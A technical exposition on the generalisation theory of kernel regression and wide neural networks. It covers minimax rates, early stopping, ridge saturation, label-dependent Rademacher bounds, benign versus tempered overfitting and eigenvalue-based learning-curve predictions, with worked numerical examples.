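The rate n^(−sb/(sb+1)) is minimax optimal over the targets that satisfy the source condition with a given s and R. For any method, this class contains a target on which the error is at least a constant times this rate. Suppose the target's components in modes m + 1 to 2m are each +a or −a, with a² about σ²/n. These components are small enough that the noise largely obscures their signs, so any method makes an error of order a² on each mode, or m/n in total. The source condition limits m because these components contribute about m · a² · m^(sb) to Σ c_i²/λ_i^s, so m can be at most about n^(1/(sb+1)). At that m, the unavoidable error m/n is of order n^(−sb/(sb+1)), the same as the upper bound.

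The hard target in this argument moves to higher modes as n grows, so a single fixed target need not be hard at every n. If the target is a combination of the first ten eigenfunctions, the bias falls exponentially with training time, and a training time proportional to log n is enough. The excess risk is then close to 1/n, although the target belongs to the class with s = 1, whose minimax rate on the circle is only n^(−2/3). The best stopping time also depends on the individual target. *Dimension-free spectral laws and the risk of spectral filters* (2026) derives formulas for the bias and variance of gradient flow that lead to a condition on this time involving the target's squared coefficients.

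Nitanda and Suzuki (2020), in *Optimal Rates for Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent under Neural Tangent Kernel Regime*, conclude from their optimal rate that no method outperforms theirs when the target has a small norm in the kernel's RKHS. This is true only in the worst-case sense. Another method can be much better on many targets in the class, but not on the hardest ones.

Knowing that a rate is optimal also gives little help in choosing a method. The Laplace kernel has the same RKHS as the ReLU NTK on the sphere, so early-stopped regression with either kernel has the same optimal rate over the same targets. Minimax rates also ignore constant factors, so the upper and lower bounds can differ by a factor of a thousand at every n and still prove the rate optimal. The theorem therefore does not show that the upper bound is close to the error on any particular data set.

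### Extending the rate to networks

Three papers extend this rate, n^(−sb/(sb+1)), from kernel methods to neural networks trained by different algorithms, each under different conditions. One of them proves it only up to logarithmic factors.

| Condition | Nitanda and Suzuki | Li and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | One hidden layer, smooth units | Two or more hidden layers, ReLU | Deep, ReLU |
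| Training | Averaged one-pass SGD with a penalty on weight movement | Gradient flow, stopped early | Gradient descent or SGD, stopped early |
| Source exponent | 1 ≤ s ≤ 2 | s > 1/(d+1), bounded target | s > 0 and s > 1 − 1/b |
| Decay exponent | Any b > 1, assumed | b = (d+1)/d, proved | Bound on the effective dimension, assumed; b = 1 allowed |
| Inputs | In the unit ball | Light-tailed, with a bounded density in R^d | On the unit sphere |
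| Regularisation | Penalty n^(−b/(sb+1)) | Time n^(b/(sb+1)) | Time n^(b/(sb+1)) |
| Width | Exponential in n | Polynomial in n and 1/λ_0 | Polynomial in n, depth and d |

In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step uses the gradient on a single example. Nitanda and Suzuki's algorithm draws a new example at every step, so the number of steps equals n, and its final network uses the average of the weights over all steps. A penalty keeps the weights near their starting values, as early stopping does in other analyses. The effective dimension again determines the variance term of their bound, with the size of the penalty in place of 1/t.

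Nitanda and Suzuki's experiment shows how much the match between target and kernel matters. The inputs lay on the unit circle, and the networks used a smooth approximation of the ReLU. They built three targets from eigenfunctions with the third- to tenth-largest eigenvalues, using the output layer's kernel for one, the input layer's kernel for another and the sum of the two kernels for the third. They trained the output layer, the input layer or both, ten times each. Training only the layer that did not match the target was markedly slower, while training both layers worked well on all three targets. The differences in difficulty between the targets therefore depended on the kernel, as the source condition predicts.

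Li and colleagues derive b for multilayer networks, so their theorem gives an explicit rate, n^(−s(d+1)/(s(d+1)+d)), in which only s is unknown. Nitanda and Suzuki give such a rate only for inputs distributed uniformly on the sphere.

Zhou and colleagues analyse both gradient descent and SGD. The total training time ηT has the same order for both, up to a logarithmic factor, but SGD takes many more and much smaller steps. It still needs less computation overall, because each SGD step computes the gradient for one example instead of all n. For s = 1 and b = 1, gradient descent computes about n^1.5 example gradients and SGD about n. At n = 50,000, gradient descent computes about 11 million example gradients and SGD about 50,000.

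### Saturation in ridge regression

Kernel ridge regression, which penalises the squared norm with weight μ, recovers a fraction λ_i/(λ_i + μ) of the i-th component. Gradient flow run for time t recovers a fraction 1 − exp(−tλ_i). With μ = 1/t, the two methods fit about the same modes. *Early stopping and non-parametric regression* (2013) proves almost identical error bounds for ridge regression and early-stopped gradient descent.

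Ridge regression and gradient flow differ on modes with large eigenvalues. Ridge regression leaves a fraction μ/(λ_i + μ) of the target's component c_i, so its squared bias on such a mode is about μ²c_i²/λ_i². This falls only as μ², however smooth the target is. Gradient flow leaves a fraction exp(−tλ_i), which falls faster than any power of 1/t. For a mode with λ_i = 1 and c_i = 1, ridge regression with μ = 0.01 has a squared bias of about 10^(−4), while gradient flow at t = 100 has a squared bias of exp(−200), or about 10^(−87).

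For ridge regression, the bias term therefore never decays faster than t^(−2), and smoothness beyond s = 2 does not improve the rate. The best rate is n^(−2b/(2b+1)). For b = 2, this is n^(−0.8), while gradient flow reaches n^(−0.89) at s = 4 and approaches n^(−1) as s grows. The limit s ≤ 2 in Nitanda and Suzuki's theorem is consistent with this, because their algorithm uses a squared penalty.

Statisticians had conjectured for decades that no choice of penalty could avoid saturation. Li, Zhang and Lin (2024) proved this in *On the Saturation Effect of Kernel Ridge Regression* for Hölder-continuous kernels and labels whose noise variance stays above some positive level. Their lower bound holds for every fixed non-zero target with s ≥ 2 and for any penalty that tends to zero. This is a stronger kind of statement than a minimax lower bound, which only has to hold for the hardest target at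 each n.

Saturation hardly matters for a ReLU kernel on image-like inputs if d is large and fixed. The target function then needs d + 1 derivatives to reach s = 2, and the rough estimates of s for real images in the previous section were all below 0.5. When n grows as a power of d, however, ridge regression can become suboptimal at a smaller s. *On the Saturation Effects of Spectral Algorithms in Large Dimensions* (2025) reviews results in which the error of ridge regression, even with the best penalty, does not always match the minimax lower bound once s exceeds 1.

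### Putting numbers into a rate

To get a value from one of these theorems, one has to go back from the rate to the full expression.

We can evaluate Zhou and colleagues' bound for gradient descent with n = 50,000, δ = 0.01, s = 1, b = 1 and the largest allowed step size, η = 1/5, assuming the network is so wide that the width terms vanish. The prescribed number of steps is 224, so t is about 45 and the bias term is about 1/45, or 0.022. The remaining terms come to about 46/50,000 times log⁴(22,400), and the logarithmic factor is about 10,000. The bound is therefore about 9.2 times an unspecified constant. Since the labels lie between −1 and 1 and the risk includes a factor of one half, a network that always outputs zero has an excess risk of at most 0.5. With the constant set to 1, the bound is smallest at about 16 steps, where its value is 0.56, still above 0.5.

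For these values of s, b and δ, the simplified statement that gives only the rate also requires n ≥ 144⁴ · 1,600, or about 7 × 10^11 examples. The prescriptions are meant for very large n. At n = 50,000, the step size prescribed for SGD would be 3.3 × 10^(−6), so the total training time after 50,000 steps would be 0.17, enough to learn at most 15% of even the leading mode.

The constant also contains R², which can be very large. For isotropic inputs with 3,072 values, the two-layer kernel from the earlier sections has an eigenvalue of 8.1 × 10^(−5) for linear functions, so a linear target with mean square 1 has R² of about 12,300 at s = 1. By t = 45, gradient flow has learned only 0.4% of this target. The formula t = n^(b/(sb+1)) correctly describes how the stopping time grows with n, but here its value is too small by a factor of several hundred.

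One therefore cannot cite the theorems as numerical guarantees for a data set of ordinary size, but this does not make them wrong or their rates uninteresting.

### A bound computed from the training labels

The main term of Arora and colleagues' bound is √(2yᵀH⁻¹y/n), where H is the kernel matrix of the two-layer ReLU network. Their theorem covers any loss that is between 0 and 1, is zero for a correct prediction, and changes no faster than the prediction. For ±1 labels, the bound also holds for the classification error. The derivation has three steps, shown here for the linearised network.

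1. Find how far the weights move. Let z_i be the network's gradient at x_i, and let Z be the matrix with columns z_1, …, z_n, so that ZᵀZ is the kernel matrix H. Gradient descent changes the weights by ZH⁻¹y in total. The squared length of this change is yᵀH⁻¹ZᵀZH⁻¹y = yᵀH⁻¹y.
2. Find how well all networks within that distance can fit noise. Let ε_i be random signs and let the weight change w have length at most B. The average of ε_i(w·z_i) over the sample can reach (B/n)‖Σ ε_i z_i‖, whose expected value is at most (B/n)√(Σ‖z_i‖²). The sum under the root is the trace of H. It equals n/2 for inputs of length 1, so the Rademacher complexity is at most B/√(2n).
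3. Apply the standard theorem that test loss exceeds training loss by at most twice the Rademacher complexity, plus a confidence term. The training loss is zero, and setting B = √(yᵀH⁻¹y) gives √(2yᵀH⁻¹y/n).

Classical Rademacher bounds failed in the random-label experiment because they covered every function the architecture can represent. Here the class contains only networks whose weights are close to their starting values, and its radius depends on the labels. When the labels are easy to fit, the weights move only a little, so the bound is small. Because the radius is not known in advance, the proof must allow for many possible radii. The confidence term is of order √(log(n/(λ_0δ))/n), where λ_0 is the smallest eigenvalue of H.

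Nitanda and Suzuki criticise results that rely on this smallest eigenvalue. It tends to zero as n grows, so they argue that the resulting rates are generally slower than the stated n^(−1/2). In this bound λ_0 affects the confidence term only through a logarithm, but yᵀH⁻¹y can grow quickly if the labels have components along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues.

A change of notation makes the main term easier to interpret. Let h_i be the eigenvalues of H, and let p_i be the share of the squared label vector that lies along the i-th eigenvector. For ±1 labels the bound is

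√(2 Σ p_i/h_i).

The eigenvalues h_i average 1/2. If a share q of the labels lies along eigenvectors with eigenvalues of 1/2 or less, the bound is at least 2√q. With two balanced classes, guessing gives a classification error of 0.5, so the bound can be lower than that only if q is below 1/16, or about 6%.

### True, random and partly random labels

Arora and colleagues tested the formula on the first two classes of MNIST and of CIFAR, with 10,000 training images and 2,000 validation images from each data set. They scaled each image to length 1 and labelled the two classes +1 and −1. They then trained the hidden layer of a network with 10,000 units by full-batch gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.001, until the loss converged. On both data sets, the formula's value rose with the test error as they randomised a growing share of the training and test labels.

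They also constructed the worst possible labels, which lie entirely along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. Training on these was extremely slow, as their theory predicts.

The theorem does not apply to the networks used in the experiments. Besides its condition on width, it requires initial weights with a standard deviation of order λ_0δ/n. Since λ_0 is at most 1/2, this is at most about 5 × 10^(−7) for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, ignoring constants, whereas the experiments used 0.01.

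For fully random labels, the bound is vacuous. As the first section showed, the reciprocals 1/h_i add up to at least 2n, so the bound is at least about 2. The sum equals 2n only if all eigenvalues are 1/2, which happens only if the kernel gives every pair of different images a similarity of zero. Real images resemble one another, which raises the bound. For instance, if every pair had an angle of 60 degrees, all eigenvalues except the largest would be 1/3 and the bound would be about 2.4.

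Partly random labels are a harder test of the bound, because a good classifier is still possible. Suppose a share p of the labels is random. Each label then has variance p(2 − p) around its mean, which adds at least 2np(2 − p) to the expected value of yᵀH⁻¹y. So the bound is typically at least 2√(p(2 − p)), even if the true labels contribute nothing.

| Share of random labels | Lowest possible classification error | Lower limit on the bound |
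|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 3% | 1.5% | 0.49 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 0.62 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.87 |
| 20% | 10% | 1.20 |
| 50% | 25% | 1.73 |
| 100% | 50% | 2.00 |

The bound exceeds the error of guessing once about 3.2% of the labels are random, which means about 1.6% are wrong. More data do not help, because the limit does not depend on n. The formula therefore gives no numerical guarantee over most of the range in which Arora and colleagues compared it with the test error.

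### Telling a vacuous bound from a useful one

To compare a bound with the trivial value, one has to add up all the bound's terms, including the confidence term, and use the same loss for both. In the standard Rademacher theorem, the confidence term is 3√(log(2/δ)/(2n)), or about 0.05 for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01.

A bound below the trivial value implies that the network learns something, but it can still be too loose to explain much of how well the network does. An example is the earlier linear target on isotropic inputs with 3,072 values, now with n = 50,000 noise-free examples and errors measured in units of the target's root-mean-square size. Here yᵀH⁻¹y is at most the target's squared norm of about 12,300, so the main term is at most √(2 · 12,300/50,000), or 0.70. Always predicting zero gives a mean absolute error of about 0.80, so the bound is barely informative. The parts of the kernel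 of degree 2 and higher act almost like a ridge penalty, and by a rough calculation the minimum-norm interpolant recovers about 94% of the target. Its error is then about 0.06, less than a tenth of the bound.

A held-out set is far better than either kind of bound for certifying a trained network. By Hoeffding's inequality, the classification error on 2,000 validation images is within 0.036 of the true error with 99% probability. The purpose of computing a kernel bound is to find out whether the eigenvalues and labels account for the low error, so the gap between the bound and the error matters.

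Ranking the data sets in the order of their test errors is a weaker result, especially when the labels are randomised. Randomised labels are harder to fit in almost every respect. Training takes longer and the weights move further, so training time or weight movement would give much the same ranking. The ordering is evidence that alignment between labels and eigenvectors is related to generalisation, but it does not show that the bound's mechanism accounts for the size of the error.

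A more demanding test would keep the labels clean and compare different tasks, or different kernels on one task. The formula needs a small change when the kernel varies, because step 2 of the derivation used the trace n/2. For a general kernel matrix K, the main term is

(2/n)√(trace(K) · yᵀK⁻¹y).

Multiplying the kernel by a constant changes the norm √(yᵀK⁻¹y) but not this quantity. In the MNIST experiment from the first section, a wavelet transform raised the norm but halved the test error. One would therefore have to compute the traces as well before concluding that the bound ranks the two kernels wrongly.

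## Deciding when to stop training on noisy labels

The theorems with optimal rates assume that training stops early, at a time that grows as n^(b/(sb+1)). On the circle, with b = 2, s = 1 and n = 1,000, training stops at about t = 100, when the kernel method has fitted about ten modes and almost all of the label noise remains in the training error. The optimal rate therefore does not carry over to networks trained to zero training error, and the original puzzle was why such networks still predict well. If the labels are noisy and the dimension is fixed, training a standard kernel method to convergence adds an error that more data do not remove. In high dimensions this error can be negligible.

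### Training to convergence in a fixed dimension

The variance from the previous section is about σ²t^(1/b)/n at time t. It reaches σ² at t = n^b, when training has fitted about as many modes as there are labels. In the circle example, this happens at t = 1,000,000.

Li and colleagues proved a lower bound for deep ReLU networks trained to convergence, with inputs uniform on the sphere and noise of non-zero variance. For every ε > 0, if n and the width are large enough, the excess risk averaged over the noise is at least a constant times n^(−ε). This rules out every power-law rate, including the n^(−2/3) that early stopping achieves on the circle for s = 1. The bound still allows the excess risk to fall to zero more slowly, for example as 1/log n.

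Such bounds follow from the fact that adding a ridge penalty to kernel regression can only lower its variance. With a penalty of n^(−θ), the variance is about σ²n^(θ/b)/n, which one can prove for any θ below b when the embedding index is 1/b. The interpolant has no penalty, so its variance is at least this large, and letting θ approach b gives a lower bound of n^(−ε). *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation* (Yang, 2025) uses a version of this argument that drops a continuity condition from an earlier proof. The proof requires a bounded kernel and a noise variance above some positive level at almost every input. Yang also measured the error in norms that count a fraction of a derivative. When the embedding index is 1/b, the error in any such norm grows with n, so the interpolant gets rougher with more data.

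Other results show that the excess risk stays above a fixed positive level. Rakhlin and Zhai (2018), in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, proved this for the Laplace kernel in odd dimensions. Their target is smooth and not identically zero, and each label is off by +1 or −1 at random. The bound holds for every kernel width, even one chosen after seeing the data. If the kernel is wide, the interpolant is smooth and misses the target by exactly 1 at each training input, so it also misses the target nearby. With n inputs in d dimensions, each of these neighbourhoods is about as wide as the spacing between inputs, n^(−1/d), and has a volume of about 1/n. Together they fill a constant fraction of the space. A very narrow kernel avoids these errors, but its interpolant drops to zero between training inputs and misses the target there.

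*Kernel interpolation in Sobolev spaces is not consistent in low dimensions* (Buchholz, 2022) extended the result to kernels whose RKHS is a Sobolev space of order between d/2 and 3d/4. This includes the ReLU NTK when d is at least 3, since its space has order (d+1)/2. For evenly spaced inputs, *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022) covers a class of translation-invariant kernels, again for any bandwidth.

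These bounds all concern exact interpolation, but real training runs stop at a finite time. *Mind the spikes* (Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) shows that stopping late does not help. For kernels on the sphere with a Sobolev RKHS of any order, including ReLU NTKs, the expected excess risk is at least a constant times σ² whenever training lasts longer than order n^b. Under Buchholz's conditions, the paper also proves a lower bound that does not depend on training time. This bound applies to any function whose training error is below σ² by a constant fraction and whose norm is at most a constant multiple of the minimum-norm interpolant's. Fitting a tenth of the noise is therefore enough to keep such a function's error from vanishing. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) extends this kind of lower bound from Hilbert spaces to Sobolev norms built from p-th powers of derivatives,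 for any finite p ≥ 1.

### Where the noise goes

We can see the harm from interpolation more clearly by splitting the kernel into its first k modes and the rest. When the eigenvalues decay slowly, the remaining modes sum to a function that has a narrow peak where its two inputs coincide and is small elsewhere. The interpolant is then a smooth fit from the first k modes plus a spike at each training input, which makes up the difference between that fit and the label.

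Suppose each spike has to absorb noise of variance σ². The coefficient of a spike is its height divided by Σ λ_i, with the sum over i > k, and its mean square over new inputs is the squared coefficient times Σ λ_i². The n spikes together therefore add about σ²n/R_k to the error, where

R_k = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i², with both sums over i > k.

R_k is the effective rank of the tail. It equals N if the tail consists of N equal eigenvalues, and it is smaller if a few dominate. The first k modes also fit some noise, as in ordinary regression, which adds about σ²k/n to the error. Interpolation is nearly harmless if R_k is much larger than n for some k much smaller than n.

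For power-law eigenvalues, R_k is about k(2b − 1)/(b − 1)², which equals d(d+2)k when b = (d+1)/d. With d = 2 and k = n/10, the smooth modes add 0.1σ², but R_k is 0.8n, so the spikes add more than σ². With d = 10 and the same k, R_k is 12n and the spikes add about 0.08σ². The spikes add less in higher dimensions because a spike of a given width relative to the spacing fills less of the space. Halving a ball's radius leaves a quarter of its area in two dimensions and about a thousandth of its volume in ten.

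### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classified learning methods by what happens to their test error as the training set grows and the labels stay noisy. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the lowest possible value, tempered if it approaches a higher but finite value, and catastrophic if it grows without limit or, in classification, if the method does no better than guessing.

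For kernel interpolation, the eigenvalues decide between the three. Mallinar and colleagues start from an approximation in which the interpolant recovers a fraction L_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ) of mode i, with κ chosen so that these fractions add up to n. The part of the test error that comes from noise is then

σ² · n/(n − Σ L_i²).

Slow eigenvalue decay makes interpolation less harmful because it spreads the noise over many modes. If 1,000 modes fully absorb the noise of 1,000 labels, each has L_i = 1 and the error is infinite. If the noise is spread over 100,000 modes, each with L_i = 0.01, then Σ L_i² is 10 and the error is 1.01σ².

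| Eigenvalue decay | Kernels | Limiting test error | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(i log^a i) with a > 1 | No well-known kernel | σ² | Benign |
| i^(−b) with b > 1 | Laplace kernel, ReLU NTK | bσ² | Tempered |
| i^(−log i) or faster | Gaussian kernel | Infinite | Catastrophic |

The factor b comes from the sums of L_i and L_i². For λ_i = i^(−b), these are close to the integrals of 1/(1 + κx^b) and 1/(1 + κx^b)². Integrating the first by parts shows that the second is 1 − 1/b times as large. Since the L_i sum to n, the test error is σ²n/(n − (1 − 1/b)n) = bσ². For the ReLU NTK, b is (d+1)/d, so the limiting excess risk is (b − 1)σ² = σ²/d.

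| Input dimension d | b | Limiting test error | Limiting excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5σ² | 0.5σ² |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1σ² | 0.1σ² |
| 3,072 | 1.0003 | 1.0003σ² | 0.0003σ² |

These values depend on treating the eigenfunctions as independent Gaussian variables, an assumption that Mallinar and colleagues acknowledge is not rigorous. In one dimension we can compare the result with an exact answer, because the Laplace interpolant approaches straight lines between neighbouring training points. At a fraction u of the way from one point to the next, its noise has variance ((1 − u)² + u²)σ², which averages to 2σ²/3. The formula gives σ², which is 50% too high. In higher dimensions, experiments with the Laplace kernel were consistent with an excess risk proportional to 1/d.

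*An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (Zhou, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) uses the same approximation to replace the separate decay rates with a single test. Let r_k be the sum of the eigenvalues after the k-th, divided by the largest of them. For a fixed kernel, overfitting is benign if k/r_k tends to 0, tempered if it tends to a finite positive value, and catastrophic if it tends to infinity. For power-law decay the limit is b − 1. The paper also shows that, for any target, the interpolant's test error is at most n/(n − Σ L_i²) times that of the best-tuned ridge regression on the same data. This bound separates the harm done by fitting noise from the difficulty of the target.

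Trained networks behaved similarly in Mallinar and colleagues' experiments. Wide residual networks that interpolated a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with flipped labels kept a non-zero error on clean test labels as n grew. On a two-class set of house-number images, the error approached zero with early stopping, even with many flipped labels. In a regression task with inputs on the sphere S^4 and labels equal to 1 plus noise, a network reached almost the best possible test error early in training, but this error rose once the training error fell below the noise level. In classification, the test error of interpolating networks rose roughly one for one with the share of flipped labels, whereas the kernel formula usually gives a factor below one in regression.

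### When the dimension grows with the data

Many proofs that interpolation is harmless let the dimension grow with n. Bartlett and co-authors gave the standard conditions for linear regression in 2020. As n grows, there must be a k for which k/n and n/R_k both tend to zero. For the error to approach the lowest possible value, r_0/n must also tend to zero. Zhou, Vardi and colleagues illustrate the first two conditions with a few strong features and very many weak ones. With 10 strong features, 100,000 equally weak ones and n = 1,000, their bound on the factor by which interpolation raises the error is about 1.03.

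On a high-dimensional sphere, harmonics of low degree act as the strong features. Suppose n grows as d^γ, and let l be the whole-number part of γ. For kernels that depend only on the inner product of the inputs, the survey by Li and colleagues gives the exact order of the interpolant's excess risk as

d^(l−γ) + d^(γ−l−1) + d^(−(l+1)s).

The first term is the noise fitted by the roughly d^l harmonics of degree up to l. The second comes from spikes, and the third comes from the part of the target with degree above l. With γ = 1.5, the first two terms are both d^(−1/2). When γ is a whole number, the first term is of order 1 and interpolation fails, so the error rises and falls repeatedly as the data set grows.

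A real data set has one n and one d, so neither limit is enough to answer the question. In the earlier example of isotropic inputs with 3,072 values and n = 50,000, degrees 0 and 1 of the two-layer ReLU kernel contain 3,073 modes, about 6% of n, and R_k for the remaining modes is about 12 million. Solving for κ gives a test error from noise of about 1.06σ². The excess over the unavoidable σ² is almost 200 times the fixed-dimension limit of 0.0003σ², and over nine-tenths of it comes from noise in the linear modes. But interpolation is still nearly harmless, because the excess is only about 0.06σ².

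One can estimate R_k without the individual tail eigenvalues. The sum of all eigenvalues is the average of K(x, x), and the sum of their squares is the average of K(x, x′)² over pairs of independent inputs. Subtracting the contributions of the leading k modes gives both tail sums, although the tail sum of squares is unreliable if those modes make up nearly all of the full sum of squares.

Interpolation may not be the best choice even where it is harmless. In their survey, Li and colleagues report that interpolation on the high-dimensional sphere reaches the minimax rate only for targets below a certain smoothness, and that regularised methods do better for smoother targets. They conclude that kernel regression may not be the right way to interpret benign overfitting in neural networks.

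In *Benign Overfitting in Deep Neural Networks under Lazy Training*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) bound the test error of deep classifiers in the kernel regime. Their data form two well-separated clusters, one for each class, with a fraction η of the labels flipped. They assume that the NTK is larger on average for two inputs of the same class than for inputs of different classes. If the network's Lipschitz constant stays bounded, the error on new noisy labels after one pass of SGD is at most η plus a term that shrinks exponentially in n². They show separately that training can make the loss on the noisy labels arbitrarily small.

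This does not contradict the lower bounds, which concern squared error. A spike can add squared error without changing the predicted class. For regression, Zhu and colleagues bound the excess risk by a quantity that levels off at a constant set by the label noise and the random initial output. They call this benign overfitting, but Mallinar and colleagues call overfitting tempered when the excess risk stays at a positive constant.

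### Building the spikes into the kernel

Interpolation can also be harmless in a fixed, low dimension if the kernel produces narrow enough spikes. Haas and colleagues add a second kernel of height ρ and very small width to an ordinary smooth kernel. The narrow kernel adds ρ to the diagonal of the kernel matrix and almost nothing to the other entries, and it contributes nothing at nearly every new input. The interpolant therefore jumps to the noisy label at each training point, but away from the training points it is almost identical to ridge regression with the smooth kernel and a penalty set by ρ.

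The spikes must be narrower than the distance between the closest pair of inputs, about n^(−2/d), and ρ must shrink slowly as n grows. With suitable choices, the interpolant reaches the optimal rate n^(−2r/(2r+d)) for a target with r > d/2 derivatives, up to a factor of log² n. The lower bounds do not rule this out, because the kernel changes with n and the spikes have a far larger norm than those bounds allow.

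For a network, the same effect requires a small, fast oscillation in the activation function. In one experiment, Haas and colleagues replaced ReLU(z) with approximately

ReLU(z) + 0.014 sin(100z + π/4)

and trained a network of 20,000 hidden units on 15 noisy points on a circle. It interpolated the labels with nearly optimal test error, while the ordinary ReLU network overfitted harmfully. Removing the sine term after training left a smooth function close to the target.

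Each kernel in this construction can have the same RKHS as the ordinary kernel and still generalise very differently. Two kernels with the same decay exponent can therefore respond differently to noise at a given n. The construction is also weak evidence that interpolation itself helps, because its smooth part is ridge regression. Standard ReLU networks do not have the oscillation that this construction uses.

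### Choosing the stopping time by validation

The best stopping time depends on s, which is hard to estimate, so in practice practitioners choose it with held-out data. Li and colleagues proved that one such procedure achieves the same rate as stopping with knowledge of s, if the labels and inputs are bounded and the network is wide enough. The procedure uses a validation set whose size is at least a fixed fraction of n and compares the network at times 1, Q, Q², and so on up to n, for any fixed Q above 1. It clips the predictions to the range of the labels and keeps the time with the lowest squared validation error.

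With Q = 2 and n = 50,000, there are 16 candidate times, the last at t = 32,768. All of them fall within one training run, so the search requires only saved copies of the network. The search also corrects for constants that the theoretical formula ignores. In the isotropic example, where the prescribed time was far too short, gradient flow with unlimited data would learn about 93% of the linear target by the last candidate time.

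The guarantee covers only how fast the error falls, so the selected network may still have a high error. Its validation error also tends to be slightly too low, because it is the lowest of several. For 2,000 validation images and 16 candidates, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.045 at 99% confidence, compared with 0.036 for a network fixed in advance. A separate test set avoids this wider margin.

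Noise in the validation labels adds σ² to the expected squared error of every candidate, so on average it does not change their order. A clear rise in validation error after the minimum means that further training is harmful, probably because the network is fitting noise. A flat curve suggests that interpolation does little harm on this data set. If the minimum comes only after the network has fitted every label, the early-stopping theorems do not describe the chosen network.

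### Checking the noise assumptions

Applying any of these theorems requires an estimate of σ². If several people label the same input independently, the variance of their labels is one estimate. Another is half the mean squared difference between the labels of nearly identical inputs, provided the target barely changes between them. If the training error is well below σ², the network has fitted noise.

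The lower bounds on excess risk are proportional to σ², so they are small when almost all labels are correct. If 1% of ±1 labels are flipped at random, σ² is about 0.04, and for d = 10 the limiting excess risk from interpolation is about 0.004. A network can therefore interpolate a carefully labelled data set and predict well without contradicting any of the negative results.

Noise in class labels also varies with the input. For labels of ±1, its variance is 1 − f⋆(x)², which is zero wherever the class is certain. Yang's bound and the late-stopping bound of Haas and colleagues require noise at almost every input, so neither applies if the classes overlap only in a small region. The early-stopping theorem of Li and colleagues assumes that the noise is independent of the input, which excludes class labels, and that it has light tails, which excludes measurements with occasional very large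 errors.

Systematic errors are harder to detect. If annotators consistently label one kind of dog as a wolf, the mistake is part of the average label f⋆(x), which every theorem treats as signal. A validation set labelled by the same people contains the same mistake, so a network that has learned the mistake will score better. Detecting the problem requires labels from an independent source.

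## Predicting the learning curve and testing it on image data

A correct upper bound can be far above the actual error. For a linear target on isotropic inputs with 3,072 values and 50,000 noise-free examples, the bound computed earlier was 0.70, while a rough calculation estimated the error at about 0.06. That calculation used equations that estimate the error itself, including constant factors, from the kernel's eigenvalues, the target's components and the noise variance. For kernel regression on images, these estimates agree closely with measured errors.

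### From eigenvalues to test error

Kernel ridge regression adds a number δ, the ridge, to each diagonal entry of the kernel matrix before inverting it. With δ = 0, the method interpolates the labels. Let c_i be the target's component on mode i and σ² the variance of the label noise. The expected test error then follows in three steps.

1. Find the positive number κ for which Σ λ_i/(λ_i + κ) + δ/κ = n.
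2. For each mode, compute L_i = λ_i/(λ_i + κ), the fraction of the target's component that the predictor recovers on average.
3. Compute the test error A · [Σ (1 − L_i)² c_i² + σ²], where A = n/(n − Σ L_i²).

Subtracting σ² from the result gives the excess risk. Mallinar and colleagues' analysis of overfitting, described in the previous section, used only the noise part, Aσ².

The predictor learns modes with eigenvalues well above κ and misses those well below it. More data lowers κ, and a larger ridge raises it. In the isotropic example, κ is about 5.3 × 10^(−6), which gives the earlier estimates of 94% recovery and an error of 0.06.

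In Step 1, the learned fractions sum to n, the number of training examples. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Eigenlearning Framework* that this holds exactly for interpolation, whatever the kernel and the training set. Interpolation maps a target function to the predictor fitted to its values at the n training inputs. Applying this map twice gives the same result as applying it once, so it is a projection, and its range has n dimensions. The trace of a projection equals the dimension of its range, and here the trace is the sum of the learned fractions over any complete orthonormal basis. Because this sum is fixed at n, a kernel that learns some functions better must learn others worse.

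The factor A measures how much regression amplifies noise. It also multiplies the part of the target that the predictor cannot recover, because that part acts like noise in the labels and disturbs the estimates of the other modes.

### A worked example

Suppose a kernel has 36 modes: four with eigenvalue 9, eight with eigenvalue 1 and 24 with eigenvalue 1/9. With n = 10 examples and no ridge, κ = 1 gives learned fractions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for the three groups. Over all 36 modes, the fractions add up to 3.6 + 4 + 2.4 = 10, which equals n, so κ = 1 is the solution. Their squares add up to 3.24 + 2 + 0.24 = 5.48, so A = 10/(10 − 5.48) ≈ 2.21.

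Now let the target have mean square 1 and lie entirely along one mode.

| Eigenvalue of the target's mode | Learned fraction | Excess risk, no noise | Excess risk, σ² = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 1/9 | 0.1 | 1.79 | 1.91 |

For the target in the last row, training on ten examples gives a higher excess risk than always predicting zero, which has an excess risk of 1, because regression attributes most of the target's variation to modes with larger eigenvalues. Simon and colleagues show that, without a ridge, the first few examples raise the error for every mode whose eigenvalue is below half of Σλ_i²/Σλ_i, which is 3.6 here.

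An eleventh example adds one unit of learning, which is divided among the modes in proportion to L_i(1 − L_i), so half-learned modes gain the most. Here, each mode with eigenvalue 1 gains about 0.055, and every other mode gains about 0.02.

A ridge of 12.4 raises κ to 3 and lowers A to 1.39. For the target with eigenvalue 9, the excess risk falls from 1.23 to 0.47 when the noise has variance 1, but rises from 0.02 to 0.09 when there is no noise.

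The equations also explain why error can rise with more data. If a kernel has only N modes, all with the same eigenvalue, and n is below N, then every L_i is n/N and the excess risk for a target of mean square 1 is

1 − n/N + σ² n/(N − n).

With N = 800 and σ² = 0.1, the predicted error is 0.6 at n = 400 and 1.0 at n = 720. Canatar and colleagues confirmed the peak at n = N in simulations with 800 Gaussian features. A long tail of small eigenvalues suppresses such peaks because it acts like a ridge penalty.

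### Where the equations come from

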